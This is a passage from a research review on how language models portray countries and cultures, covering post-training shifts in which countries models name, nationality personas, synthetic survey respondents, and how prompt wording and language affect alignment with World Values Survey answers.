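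Before post-training, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned India most, 200 times against 164 for Japan. Afterwards, India's mentions fell to 121 and Japan's rose to 407. Post-training also tends to make a model's answers less varied, which might exaggerate an existing lead, but that doesn't explain why Japan overtook India. Something in the fine-tuning examples, or in the style of answer they teach, seems to favour Japan in particular.

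One clue is that post-training data has a smaller share of texts with cultural content than pretraining data. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used Cohere's Command A model to label 5.6 million texts from public training collections for cultural content. The share was 65% in a sample of pretraining text and 12% in Dolci, a fine-tuning collection made for Olmo 3. It was 18% in a collection used to teach models which answers people prefer, and under 1% in one used to teach reasoning. Much of the drop comes from a shift to mathematics, which makes up 42% of the labelled Dolci examples and 89% of the reasoning ones. But the share also falls within subjects, for example from 88% in pretraining to 49% in Dolci for the humanities and arts.

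The real drop is probably smaller, because Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the user's side of post-training examples, and a long web page is more likely than a short request to mention something cultural. Their pretraining sample also contained far more text in smaller languages than a typical training mix does. It is also not always clear what counts as cultural. On English texts, the model's agreement with the majority of three human judges was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.32.

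If so few fine-tuning examples concern culture, a modest number about one country could strongly influence which country a model mentions. Nobody appears to have tested whether Japan is unusually common in Dolci. This would be easy to test, because Sahu and colleagues also labelled the countries each text is about and released the data.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found that post-training increased American answers in every model family they compared, which seems to conflict with the mixed results for the United States above. The tasks may explain the difference. Mor-Lan and colleagues let models list several answers, and post-trained models listed more of them, often including the American one. The more answers post-training added, the more the American share rose (a correlation of 0.95). The questions behind the Japan result allowed only a single place, which left less room to add an American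 one.

Borah and colleagues suggested that post-training pushes models towards Western norms. These comparisons show that post-training changes which countries models mention, but Japan is not a Western country, and a model can mention a country more often without adopting its norms.

### Which countries a persona names

Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country also changes which countries it mentions. *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, answer as people from 193 countries. It asked each persona which nation came to mind on hearing an adjective from a list of 516, and balanced positive and negative adjectives for the analysis.

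When the instruction said only "a person", the 20 most frequent answers were all countries in the Asia-Pacific region or in the United Nations group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. When it gave a nationality, African and Latin American countries also appeared in the top 20. Personas named their own country 17.3 percentage points more often than personas in general named it, and their own region 34.5 points more often. The British persona, for example, answered "United Kingdom" about 21% of the time. Still, the Western group accounted for about 46% of all answers, and the United States alone for 16%.

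This resembles the preference for local subjects in Wikipedia reading, but it is hard to say whether 17 points is too much or too little, because no one has asked people in 193 countries what "brutal" or "generous" brings to mind. The prompt also told the model to stay in strict accordance with the nature of its identity, which could encourage exaggeration.

The personas' opinions followed familiar rivalries. The Russian persona gave Ukraine the lowest share of positive adjectives, and the Indian persona gave Pakistan the lowest. Personas from most regions described Japan and Switzerland with mainly positive adjectives. That may be one reason Japan is such a common example elsewhere, since post-training rewards models for being agreeable, but no study has tested the connection.

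Kamruzzaman and Kim then asked the personas questions from two 2023 opinion polls. The models matched Americans' views of other countries better than they matched foreign views of the United States. On how Americans see ten other countries, the correlations between the models' rankings and the poll ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. On how people in ten countries see the United States, they ranged from −0.06 for GPT-4o to 0.69 for Llama 3.1 70B.

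The questions may explain part of this gap. Americans' opinions of other countries ranged from 9% favourable for Russia and North Korea to 88% for Canada, and a model can rank such extremes correctly with little knowledge. Opinions of the United States varied less, with 52% to 65% of people viewing it favourably in seven of the ten countries.

The personas also understated these differences. Averaged over the five models, every persona was at least 80% favourable towards the United States, while real opinion ranged from 44% in Hungary to 93% in Poland. The Hungarian persona, at 93%, was almost as favourable as the Polish one, at 95%. The spread ratio was 0.40, and most of the remaining spread came from the French persona, which was less favourable than the others.

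### Which countries resemble one another

Studies that score each country separately can't show whether a model understands how countries relate to one another. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares 170 countries at once in nine areas of culture, such as food, religion, holidays and currency. Its method works in three steps, according to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account from a university in Abu Dhabi that specialises in AI:

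1. The researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives to each possible answer.
2. They calculate how similar the answers are for every pair of countries, which produces a map of the countries that the model treats as alike.
3. They summarise the map with two numbers. *Effective rank* measures how many distinct patterns of answers there are, and the *spectral gap ratio* measures how much the countries have in common.

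Together, these numbers distinguish kinds of variation that a single score would combine. House numbers follow a few patterns that nearly all countries share, while currencies follow many patterns with little overlap. Religions follow a few patterns that divide countries into groups. The researchers expect food to follow many overlapping patterns, because neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes.

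All eight models instead treated food like currency, as though each country's cuisine were entirely its own. The researchers suggest that models learn national dishes as separate labels, such as sushi for Japan, and miss what cuisines have in common. This would be a form of stereotyping that exaggerates the differences between neighbouring countries, whereas other studies have mostly found that models understate differences between countries.

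The human evidence for this is limited. The researchers asked 80 people from 16 world regions to rank the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. People placed national dishes near the country-specific end, close to currency, much as the models did. But the ranking measured only expected variation, so it doesn't show whether people think neighbouring countries have similar cuisines. Recipes or records of what people eat would be a better test.

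Model size made little difference. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model matched the human ranking better than its 70-billion-parameter one, and Gemma's 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions scored about the same. The only very poor result came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which treated all countries as alike in every area. But none of the eight models had more than 70 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only in English and didn't include the large commercial systems.

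The researchers also tested whether a better map of cultures makes a model more useful. Six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o using ten volunteers' descriptions of their breakfasts. The Llama models, which had done well on the maps, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes than the Gemma models, which had done better on tests of facts. Two model families are too few to show that the maps were the reason. Seven of the volunteers later read some of the conversations. They ranked the models in a similar order to the automated judge, but found the recipes repetitive and clichéd. According to MBZUAI, most were minor variations on a single dish.

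## Evidence from simulating real survey respondents one by one

A country persona represents a whole population, so it can't show whether a model can predict how people within a country differ. To test that, researchers create a *synthetic respondent* for each participant in a real survey. They prompt the model with the person's age, sex, place of residence and other recorded traits, tell it to answer as that person, and give it the same survey questions.

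Because each synthetic answer has a matching human answer, researchers can make two comparisons. They can compare individuals and check, for example, whether the model predicts which Peruvians are more patient than others. They can also average the answers by country and check whether the model predicts how patient Peruvians are compared with Swedes. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

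Early results from American elections were encouraging. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the traits of real voters. On average, the synthetic voters had a 39.1% probability of choosing Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential election, compared with 40.4% in the survey. A year later, Bisbee and colleagues also got realistic averages, but the links between people's traits and their opinions often differed from those in the real survey data.

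Other researchers tried the method outside politics and outside the United States. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* applied it to the Eysenck questionnaire, a personality test. *Beyond WEIRD* used GPT-4 to simulate people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on subjects such as sustainability and financial literacy. The simulated answers correlated less strongly with the human answers outside the United States. Three countries are too few to show a pattern, but two later studies each covered more than 60.

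### Economic preferences in 74 countries

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, a February 2026 preprint, repeated the Global Preference Survey with language models. The original survey measured six preferences among about 80,000 people in 76 countries.

| Preference | What people did in the survey |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose between a coin toss for money and a certain payment, and rated their willingness to take risks |
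| Patience | Chose between money today and more money in a year, and rated their willingness to wait for a benefit |
| Negative reciprocity | Rated their willingness to punish unfair treatment and to take revenge |
| Positive reciprocity | Rated their willingness to return a favour, and chose a thank-you present for a helpful stranger |
| Altruism | Rated their willingness to give to good causes, and decided how much of a windfall to donate |
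| Trust | Rated how far they assume that others have only the best intentions |

The survey's designers checked these questions against choices that people make in experiments, often for real money. The answers are therefore better evidence of behaviour than ordinary opinions are, although nobody in the survey itself won or gave away anything. The six are closer to what people care about and prefer than to interests, in the sense of subjects people pay attention to.

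The researchers tested seven models between August 2024 and October 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each prompt gave the respondent's age, sex, region, country and self-rated maths ability. The researchers used Google Translate to put nearly all the prompts into the language of the original interview, and gave sums of money in local currency. They also ran GPT-4o mini entirely in English, which made eight set-ups with about 70,000 synthetic respondents each. They sent each question to the model separately, so a synthetic respondent's earlier answers could not affect its later ones.

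#### Differences between people in the same country

For each country, preference and set-up, the researchers correlated the synthetic answers with the human ones. On average, 84.6% of these correlations were positive. The share was 98.7% for risk-taking, 97.3% for patience and 92.5% for altruism, but only 50.7% for trust, about what chance would give.

A positive correlation can still be very weak, and other figures from the study suggest that these were. When a model rated one person a unit higher than another on a preference, the real difference averaged only 0.09 units. After the researchers controlled for sex, age and self-rated maths ability, the figure fell to 0.02. Anyone who already knows these traits would therefore learn very little more from the model's prediction.

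The models also exaggerated how much the traits reveal about a person. People who consider themselves good at maths are slightly more willing to take risks, and this link was about four times as strong in the synthetic data. Some exaggeration is expected, because a model given five facts about each person has little else to base their differences on, but it makes the simulated people more like caricatures.

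The overall result for trust was poor, but the models differed widely. The correlation was positive in 85% of countries for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and in only 22% for GPT-4o. One mistake could explain much of this difference. Real people who rate themselves good at maths are a little more trusting, but four of the set-ups, including GPT-4o and both Gemini models, simulated them as *less* trusting. Those four set-ups had positive correlations in fewer than 40% of countries. These models may have learned to associate mathematical people with scepticism.

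#### Differences between countries

According to the preprint, the models agree less well with people when responses are averaged by country, even though averaging should make prediction easier by canceling out personal quirks. The country averages were reliable enough for near-perfect agreement, with a split-half reliability of 0.98 for people and 0.99 for the models.

One test used 35 published findings about how national preferences relate to other features of a country. The researchers counted a finding as reproduced if the synthetic data showed a statistically significant correlation in the same direction. GPT-4o did best, reproducing 13 of the 35, and GPT-4o mini run in local languages did worst, reproducing one. Across all eight set-ups, 53 of 280 attempts succeeded. (The preprint's table gives a total of 58, but its rows and columns both add up to 53.) In another 28 attempts, the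 correlation was significant in the wrong direction. If the synthetic data had no relation to the human data, about 14 correlations would be significant in each direction by chance, so the synthetic data seem to reflect real national differences, but only weakly.

The best-known of these findings is that people in richer countries are more patient. In the real survey data, countries' average patience correlated at 0.63 with the logarithm of income per person. In the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from −0.29 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose simulated respondents tended to be less patient in richer countries, to 0.29 for GPT-4o.

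The models made the opposite kind of error with altruism. People in countries with strong family ties were slightly more altruistic, with a correlation of 0.27. Six of the eight set-ups reproduced this pattern but exaggerated it, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.57. The models may have turned a weak tendency into a stereotype of warm, family-centred societies.

In another comparison, the models reproduced differences between groups of individuals, such as men and women, more often than differences between cultures. The researchers divided the countries into halves on 15 cultural measures, such as Hofstede's scores and the two axes of the WVS map, and checked whether the gap in preferences between the halves was similar for people and models. It was similar in 49.6% of cases, compared with 77.1% when they divided individuals by sex, age or maths ability. The set-ups also agreed with one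 another much less about cultural differences (an average correlation of 0.30) than about differences between those groups of individuals (0.82).

This may depend on the subject. Even the small model in Wang's European test captured some national differences in social attitudes. People write far more about where Europeans are religious or opposed to immigration than about where they would give a stranger a thank-you present.

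Prompting in the local language brought no obvious benefit. GPT-4o mini reproduced seven of the 35 findings when prompted in English and one when prompted in local languages. The comparison is flawed, though, because the program used for the local-language run mistakenly treated answers of 0 on rating scales as missing and repeated the question until the model gave another number.

#### How much the synthetic answers varied

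Synthetic respondents gave far fewer different answers than people did. On the trust question, which has 11 possible answers, the models used roughly three on average, about a quarter as many as real respondents in the same country. GPT-3.5 Turbo used the most, about seven. DeepSeek V3 gave every simulated person in Botswana the same altruism score. This flattening within populations occurred even though the prompts described thousands of different people.

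The comparison is also incomplete for some countries. To keep the translation manageable, the researchers simulated only respondents who had been interviewed in their country's most common interview language. The simulations therefore covered 29% of respondents in Rwanda, 32% in South Africa and half in India. Results for these countries describe one language group and should not be taken to represent the whole nation.

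### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, gave models much more information about each person. They described 1,000 WVS respondents from each of 64 countries using up to 46 traits, including income, health, religion and confidence in the police. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B then predicted how satisfied each person was with life, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers asked for a prediction about "this person", so the models did not have to play a role.

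For comparison, the researchers fitted a regression on the same traits, using 80% of the respondents, and tested it on the other 20%. Its average error was 1.37 points. The language models' average errors were 15% to 31% larger, ranging from 1.57 points for Llama and GPT-4o mini to 1.80 for Gemma. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say the 0.43-point gap between Gemma and the regression is comparable to the effect of losing a job or getting married.

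The regression had a large advantage because it was fitted to about 51,000 real answers to the question, while the language models were given none. A model that ranked everyone correctly but placed them all half a point too high would score worse than the regression on this measure. The result shows that researchers who have survey data should use a regression. It is weaker evidence about countries without surveys, where the fair comparison would be with a regression fitted to other countries' data.

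#### Muted national differences

After the researchers accounted for income, health, employment and the other traits, respondents' actual life satisfaction still varied by country, from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than Americans with similar traits, and Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans were much less satisfied.

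Although the prompts named the country, the models missed the size of the national differences and much of their pattern. The differences they produced were mostly within half a point of zero, and Llama's were within 0.2 points, a range about an eighth as wide as the human one. The models gave the three Latin American countries differences near or below zero, and made the three least satisfied countries only slightly less satisfied than the United States.

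The models also applied the same relationships in every country. A higher income raises satisfaction more in less developed countries than in developed ones, presumably because the extra money pays for more urgent needs, but all four models predicted nearly the same effect in both. In general, they gave too little weight to income and to how free people feel, and too much to education, unemployment and poor health.

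#### Two explanations for the errors

The models' errors were larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that mostly comes from rich, well-connected countries. Another explanation is that the models, and to a lesser extent the regression, did worst on people who rated their lives at 4 or below. If more people in poor countries are that dissatisfied, errors would be larger there regardless of the training text.

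In the virtual preference survey, the models also agreed slightly better with people in more developed countries, but the number of internet users in a country made no clear difference. If the amount of text were decisive, the models should agree better with people in India than with people in Denmark. Men's and women's preferences differ more in rich countries, and the models' success depended mostly on traits such as sex, which may explain part of the advantage of rich countries.

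Pataranutaporn and colleagues' other explanation is that models rely on how closely words are associated rather than on how strongly things affect people. Public discussion often treats education as a mark of success, for instance, though surveys show that it adds little to life satisfaction once income and health are known. They tested this with invented facts:

1. They gave the models fabricated research papers in which one fictional experience, such as listening to unicorn voices, made people more satisfied and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, made them less satisfied.
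2. They wrote five further descriptions whose meaning moved gradually from one experience to the other, and did not mention these in the papers.
3. They asked the models to predict life satisfaction for all seven.

The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed gradually from one end to the other. This trend reversed when the researchers swapped which experience was good, and disappeared when they used papers on unrelated subjects. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction but barely differed from those in the comparison condition.

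This shows that the models generalise from similarity of meaning, but not that doing so caused the errors about education and income. A person who knew only that unicorn voices are good and dinosaurs are bad would probably also place a mixture of the two in the middle. For real traits, by contrast, the models had been trained on plenty of research.

In a last experiment, the researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries than elsewhere. Without this information, Claude had rated Ethiopians, Kenyans, Nigerians and Zimbabweans as about as satisfied as Americans in similar circumstances, or more so. With it, Claude's predictions for them fell well below the American level and closer to the real answers, though a gap remained. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, even though the added sentence didn't mention that region.

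#### When the model predicts the average directly

Simulating people one at a time may be a poor way to find out what a model has learned about a country. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) instead gave four models national statistics for 125 countries and had them predict how willing people in each country believe others are to pay towards fighting climate change. The predictions were accurate, especially Claude's. Powdthavee also worked on the well-being study, so the different conclusions do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

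The two studies differ in more than the unit of prediction. National statistics may predict beliefs about climate action better than they predict happiness, and the model did not have to infer what the country was like. Still, the result fits Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that models match people most closely when they are asked for a prediction.

A model that predicts opinions accurately may still be unreliable for testing a campaign on synthetic respondents. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) compared models with people on individual answers, the ranking of countries and the effects of an intervention. Models that reproduced the pattern of answers did not necessarily reproduce how the intervention changed them.

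### Taste in music

Ma and colleagues' study comes closest of these tests to measuring what people find interesting, although it covers only the United States. It used 9,249 people from the 2012 Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, who had said which of 17 kinds of music they liked listening to. The researchers told GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 that the year was 2012 and described each person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and whether they lived in a city. They ran each description 60 times in total across the three models, producing 554,940 synthetic respondents.

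The table shows the percentage who liked a selection of the genres.

| | People | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| Country | 44 | 77 | 77 | 74 |
| Pop | 37 | 50 | 46 | 49 |
| Jazz | 28 | 65 | 32 | 57 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 76 | 89 |
| Hip-hop | 19 | 18 | 24 | 19 |
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 45 | 61 |
| Latin | 18 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Opera | 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

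Real people liked 24% of the genres on average, and synthetic respondents liked 40% to 46%. Ma and colleagues report that this overestimate was largest for "nonpopular" genres, meaning those that hardly appeared on the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, between 2005 and 2012. The label is misleading because these genres include classic rock, which more people in the survey liked than any other genre.

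Most of the excess synthetic fans went to older American styles like gospel, folk, bluegrass and blues. The genres that people in the survey liked least, such as opera, reggae and electronic music, had roughly the right share of synthetic fans or too few, so a general habit of saying yes can't explain the excess. The models seem to overestimate how much the typical American listener likes traditional American music.

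The models do much better when the same figures are treated as a topic ranking. The Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of the 17 genres and people's ranking is 0.75 for GPT-4.1, 0.78 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chance would rarely produce more than 0.5. These scores are far higher than any in the Yahoo! Answers study. The United States is probably the easiest country for these models, and questions such as whether Americans like rock more than opera are easy. But the gap is another reason to suspect that the human rankings in the Yahoo! Answers study were partly responsible for its lower scores.

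#### Which tastes go together

A model can match how popular each genre is in a population without matching which genres the same people like. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly each of the 136 pairs of genres went together, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The average was similar for people (0.26) and models (0.25), but the models linked the wrong genres, and the human and synthetic values correlated at only 0.06 across the pairs.

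Among real people, liking blues was linked to liking classic rock, with a Cramér's V of 0.40. Among synthetic respondents this fell to 0.04, which was almost inevitable because nearly all of them liked classic rock. The link between hip-hop and bluegrass rose from 0.07 to 0.61. Cramér's V has no sign, so the rise could mean that synthetic hip-hop fans tended to like bluegrass or that they tended not to. The second is more likely, with the models assigning the two genres to opposite kinds of people, while real listeners don't divide so neatly.

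The links with sex and income support that reading. In the survey, women were 11 percentage points more likely than comparable men to like Broadway musicals, and the models widened that gap to roughly 56 points. Women were also 5 points more likely to like country music, which doesn't fit the stereotype, and the models almost erased this difference. Income had little to do with real respondents' tastes, but well-off synthetic respondents preferred classical music and jazz. Ma and colleagues compare this to mid-20th-century class divisions.

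People from minorities were not harder to simulate overall. The synthetic lists of genres differed slightly more from people's own lists for white, richer and better-educated respondents. A simple shortage of training text would have produced the opposite pattern.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found a related problem with opinions when they compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitudes. The synthetic respondents' attitudes were more closely correlated than real people's, so one opinion better predicted the others. A model that makes people too consistent will miss those with unexpected combinations of traits, such as retired farmers who like hip-hop, and a country contains many such people.

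### Newer models

Most of the models above date from 2025 or earlier. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 and found that it predicted Americans' choices about their lives better than another person's choice did. A model can meet this standard just by always predicting the majority choice. If 60% of people prefer one of two options, a model that always picks that option will be right 60% of the time, while two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time.

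*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) covered more countries but did not simulate individuals. The researchers told five models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, only which of 193 countries a user came from. The models then decided on the user's behalf whether to accept payments of $1 to $25 for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The payment at which a model switched from refusing to accepting was its price for an hour of that user's time.

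All five models set the highest average price for Europeans, and most set the lowest for Africans. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, accepted about $1.10 for an African user's hour and $6.30 for a European's. The exact prices are unreliable for some models. Under one wording of the prompt, Mistral Large 3 required $25 for users from every country.

Average household income or consumption per person explained more than 80% of the variation between countries in the prices set by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GDP per person explained 54% for GLM-5.2 and 64% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A human measure of national patience explained less than 30% for every model, and even that link may come from income, because people in richer countries tend to be more patient. Patience is also a poor comparison because waiting a year for a larger sum is different from sitting in a waiting room for an hour. Testing whether the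 models' prices match what people want would require asking people in those countries what an hour's delay is worth to them.

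## Evidence from value surveys and the wording of the country prompt

Value surveys measure approval rather than interest, but they allow better controlled experiments than the other human records. Large samples in each country have answered the same questions, so researchers can change a few words in a prompt and measure whether the model's answers move closer to the answers people in a given country gave.

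### Four ways to mention a country

Wedgwood and colleagues ran such an experiment in July 2026. They took 101 questions from the latest WVS round, which ran from 2017 to 2022, and put them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used seven languages and 13 countries. Arabic, for example, served for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Each question came in four versions:

- *Language only* gave the question in the local language and mentioned no country.
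- *User's country* added "I am from Egypt."
- *Persona* added "Answer as if you are from Egypt."
- *Prediction* added "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

The comparison group for the last three versions was everyone interviewed in that language in that country, so "Canada" here means French-speaking Canadians. The starting point was the model's answer to the same question in English with no country named. The table shows directional alignment, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much each version reduced the gap between the model's answers and people's.

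| | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 to adopt a persona reduced the gap from 0.344 to 0.313, and asking it for a prediction reduced the gap from 0.343 to 0.270. Even the better wording closed only about a fifth of the gap. Asking Claude for a prediction changed its answers by an average of 0.209 but brought them only 0.019 closer to people's.

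Removing a fifth of the error is a better result than it sounds, because a single answer can't match a whole distribution. If people split 10/40/40/10 over four ordered answers, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.23. Much of GPT-5.4's remaining gap of 0.270 could therefore reflect disagreement among people rather than mistakes by the model. Daryani and colleagues compared newer models with countries' positions on a cultural map, which avoids this problem. In that comparison, naming the country removed more than half of the error.

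Claude is the exception to the general pattern because its three country wordings performed almost equally. It started closer to people than GPT-5.4 did, which left less room for improvement, but that can't be the whole explanation because Qwen started about as close as Claude and gained more from the prediction wording.

Refusals make Gemini's score hard to compare with the others. Gemini improved the most, but it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with about 97% for GPT-5.4 and 93% for Claude. Most of its refusals were in Arabic, with some in Russian and Hindi. If Gemini tended to refuse the questions it would have got wrong, its score is too high.

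### Which subjects and countries improve

Naming a country helped most with religion. On questions about religion and science, the prediction wording reduced the gap by 0.187 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen and by 0.175 for Gemini, and Claude also improved most clearly on these questions. Answers about gender roles improved too, though less evenly, as did answers about whether freedom matters more than security.

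Trust in institutions, the fairness of elections and accountability for corruption were much harder to predict. Qwen's predictions on trust and democracy were slightly worse when the prompt named a country than when it named none. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians are more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic.

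Predictions for Jordan improved most in three of the four models, and there were also good gains for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. People's answers in these countries differ from the models' default answers on several subjects at once, so a rough idea of the country is enough to move the predictions in the right direction. When the differences are small, a rough idea can make the predictions worse. When Qwen predicted answers for Great Britain, French-speaking Canada and the United States, about 40% of its answers got worse and only about a quarter got better.

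This pattern probably arises because countries have reputations for some things and not for others. Many texts mention that Jordan is a religious country, which matches the survey results, but far fewer discuss how much Jordanians trust their courts. If this explanation is right, good results on religion are not evidence that models represent interests well, because people rarely write about how often Jordanians look up pets or consumer electronics.

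### Predicting a population and playing one

Asking a model to predict a population's answers worked better than telling it to answer as a member of that population in all 13 countries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in seven for Claude. A model can evidently have information about a population that it doesn't use when it answers as a member.

This may be partly because a persona leaves most of the person undefined. "Answer as if you are from Egypt" could describe a secular student in Cairo, and a model may fill in the missing details from its own default views. Post-training may also contribute, since it discourages models from expressing opinions that users could find offensive. A model can predict that most Egyptians would call men better political leaders without expressing that opinion itself, but it has to express it when playing an Egyptian. Wedgwood and colleagues did not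 test either explanation.

The scoring also favours prediction. In the 10/40/40/10 example, a perfect predictor would always choose one of the two middle answers and have a gap of 0.23. A perfect actor would play a different person each time, so 20% of its answers would be at the extremes, and its average gap would be 0.29. That difference is slightly larger than the difference between GPT-5.4's gaps under the two wordings. In practice the effect is probably smaller, because models that simulate people tend to repeat a few answers and vary less than people do. Asking each question a hundred times instead of once would settle the matter, since a good actor's answers would then have the same spread as the population's.

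The prompts may also have made predictions less accurate because every version ended by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option closest to its *own* view. A prompt that asked only for a prediction might have worked better.

A market researcher who wants to know what Kenyans think can ask the model for a prediction. Someone building a game character or a simulated focus group needs the model to play a Kenyan, and would get less accurate answers than a prediction would give.

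Asking a model to answer as someone of a given nationality can also produce caricature. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering as a Dutch person, described the ideal job as running bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields, with a stop for craft beer. Llama 3.1 70B, answering as a Russian, began several responses with "Comrade".

Leaving out the persona also causes a problem, because it is then unclear who is answering. In the same study, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not important at all, with the explanation that an AI has no need for leisure. Some of the change in answers that researchers attribute to naming a country may come from telling the model to answer as a human.

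### Asking in the local language

In Wedgwood and colleagues' experiment, changing only the language of the questions moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from people's answers. If models learned about each country mainly from texts in its language, asking in Arabic should have made their answers more like Egyptians'.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested this on ten models from 2023 to 2025, using 63 survey questions and 11 languages, each matched with one country. The table shows the average correlations with people's answers across countries for two of Hofstede's dimensions, individualism and indulgence (the freedom to enjoy life).

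| | Individualism | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no nationality | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Local language and nationality | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| English and nationality | 0.78 | 0.66 |

With 11 countries, a single model can reach a correlation of 0.6 by chance, so the exact values are uncertain. But across the whole set of questions, naming the nationality also helped more than changing the language, and doing both was no better than naming the nationality in English.

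Differences between languages can also come from the translation of the questionnaire. The English survey asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The official German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version about sex outside a formal relationship such as marriage. A model's stricter answer in Arabic may just reflect this difference in wording.

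Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reached a more favourable conclusion about prompting in the local language. They asked eight models what percentage of people would choose each answer to 144 WVS questions. Switching to the local language improved the match with the survey results in over 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries. The table shows the scores for the two newest models, where 1 is a perfect match.

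| | English, no country | Local language, no country | English, persona | Local language, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, China | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| GPT-5, Germany | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| DeepSeek-R1, China | 0.817 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.883 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Germany | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.888 | 0.905 |

The 82% includes improvements of any size, and some were tiny. Once the prompt gave GPT-5 a persona, using the local language added 0.003 for China and nothing for Germany. It still added about 0.02 for DeepSeek-R1. The language of a prompt seems to help mostly by indicating the country, so it made little difference to the strongest model when the prompt already named the country.

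The two experiments may disagree about language because the models answered in different ways. A small shift in stated percentages, such as from 30% to 35%, can count as an improvement, but a model that has to pick one option either switches to another or keeps the same answer. Stated percentages can also match people's answers exactly, so they measure a persona's effect more fairly. The English persona closed 37% of GPT-5's distance from Chinese opinion and 26% of its distance from German opinion.

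### Models made in China

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The Chinese models might be expected to answer more like Chinese people, because China's government requires models developed there to embed socialist values and Chinese companies presumably have good access to Chinese text. The models answered 19 WVS questions about whether actions such as divorce or tax evasion are justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire about moral principles such as care, loyalty and purity. Each model answered every item 20 times each in English and Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American persona or neither.

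All 20 models answered both the World Values Survey (WVS) and a moral questionnaire more like Americans than like Chinese people. The researchers measured similarity with a version of cosine similarity that removes each respondent's tendency to give high or low ratings. On the WVS, the models' similarity to Americans was higher by about 0.30. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China, and on the moral questionnaire it was not reliably smaller. Answering in a respondent's own language raised similarity by about 0.04 on the WVS, as did using a persona of the same nationality. On the moral questionnaire, each raised it by less than 0.02.

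A few questions account for much of the difference. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and rated hitting children and claiming benefits dishonestly as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others, while the Chinese respondents gave these only average ratings. Haslett and colleagues suggest that developers everywhere train models to be harmless, and that this training happens to produce answers like those Americans give. They also mention that Chinese companies may have trained their models partly on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek.

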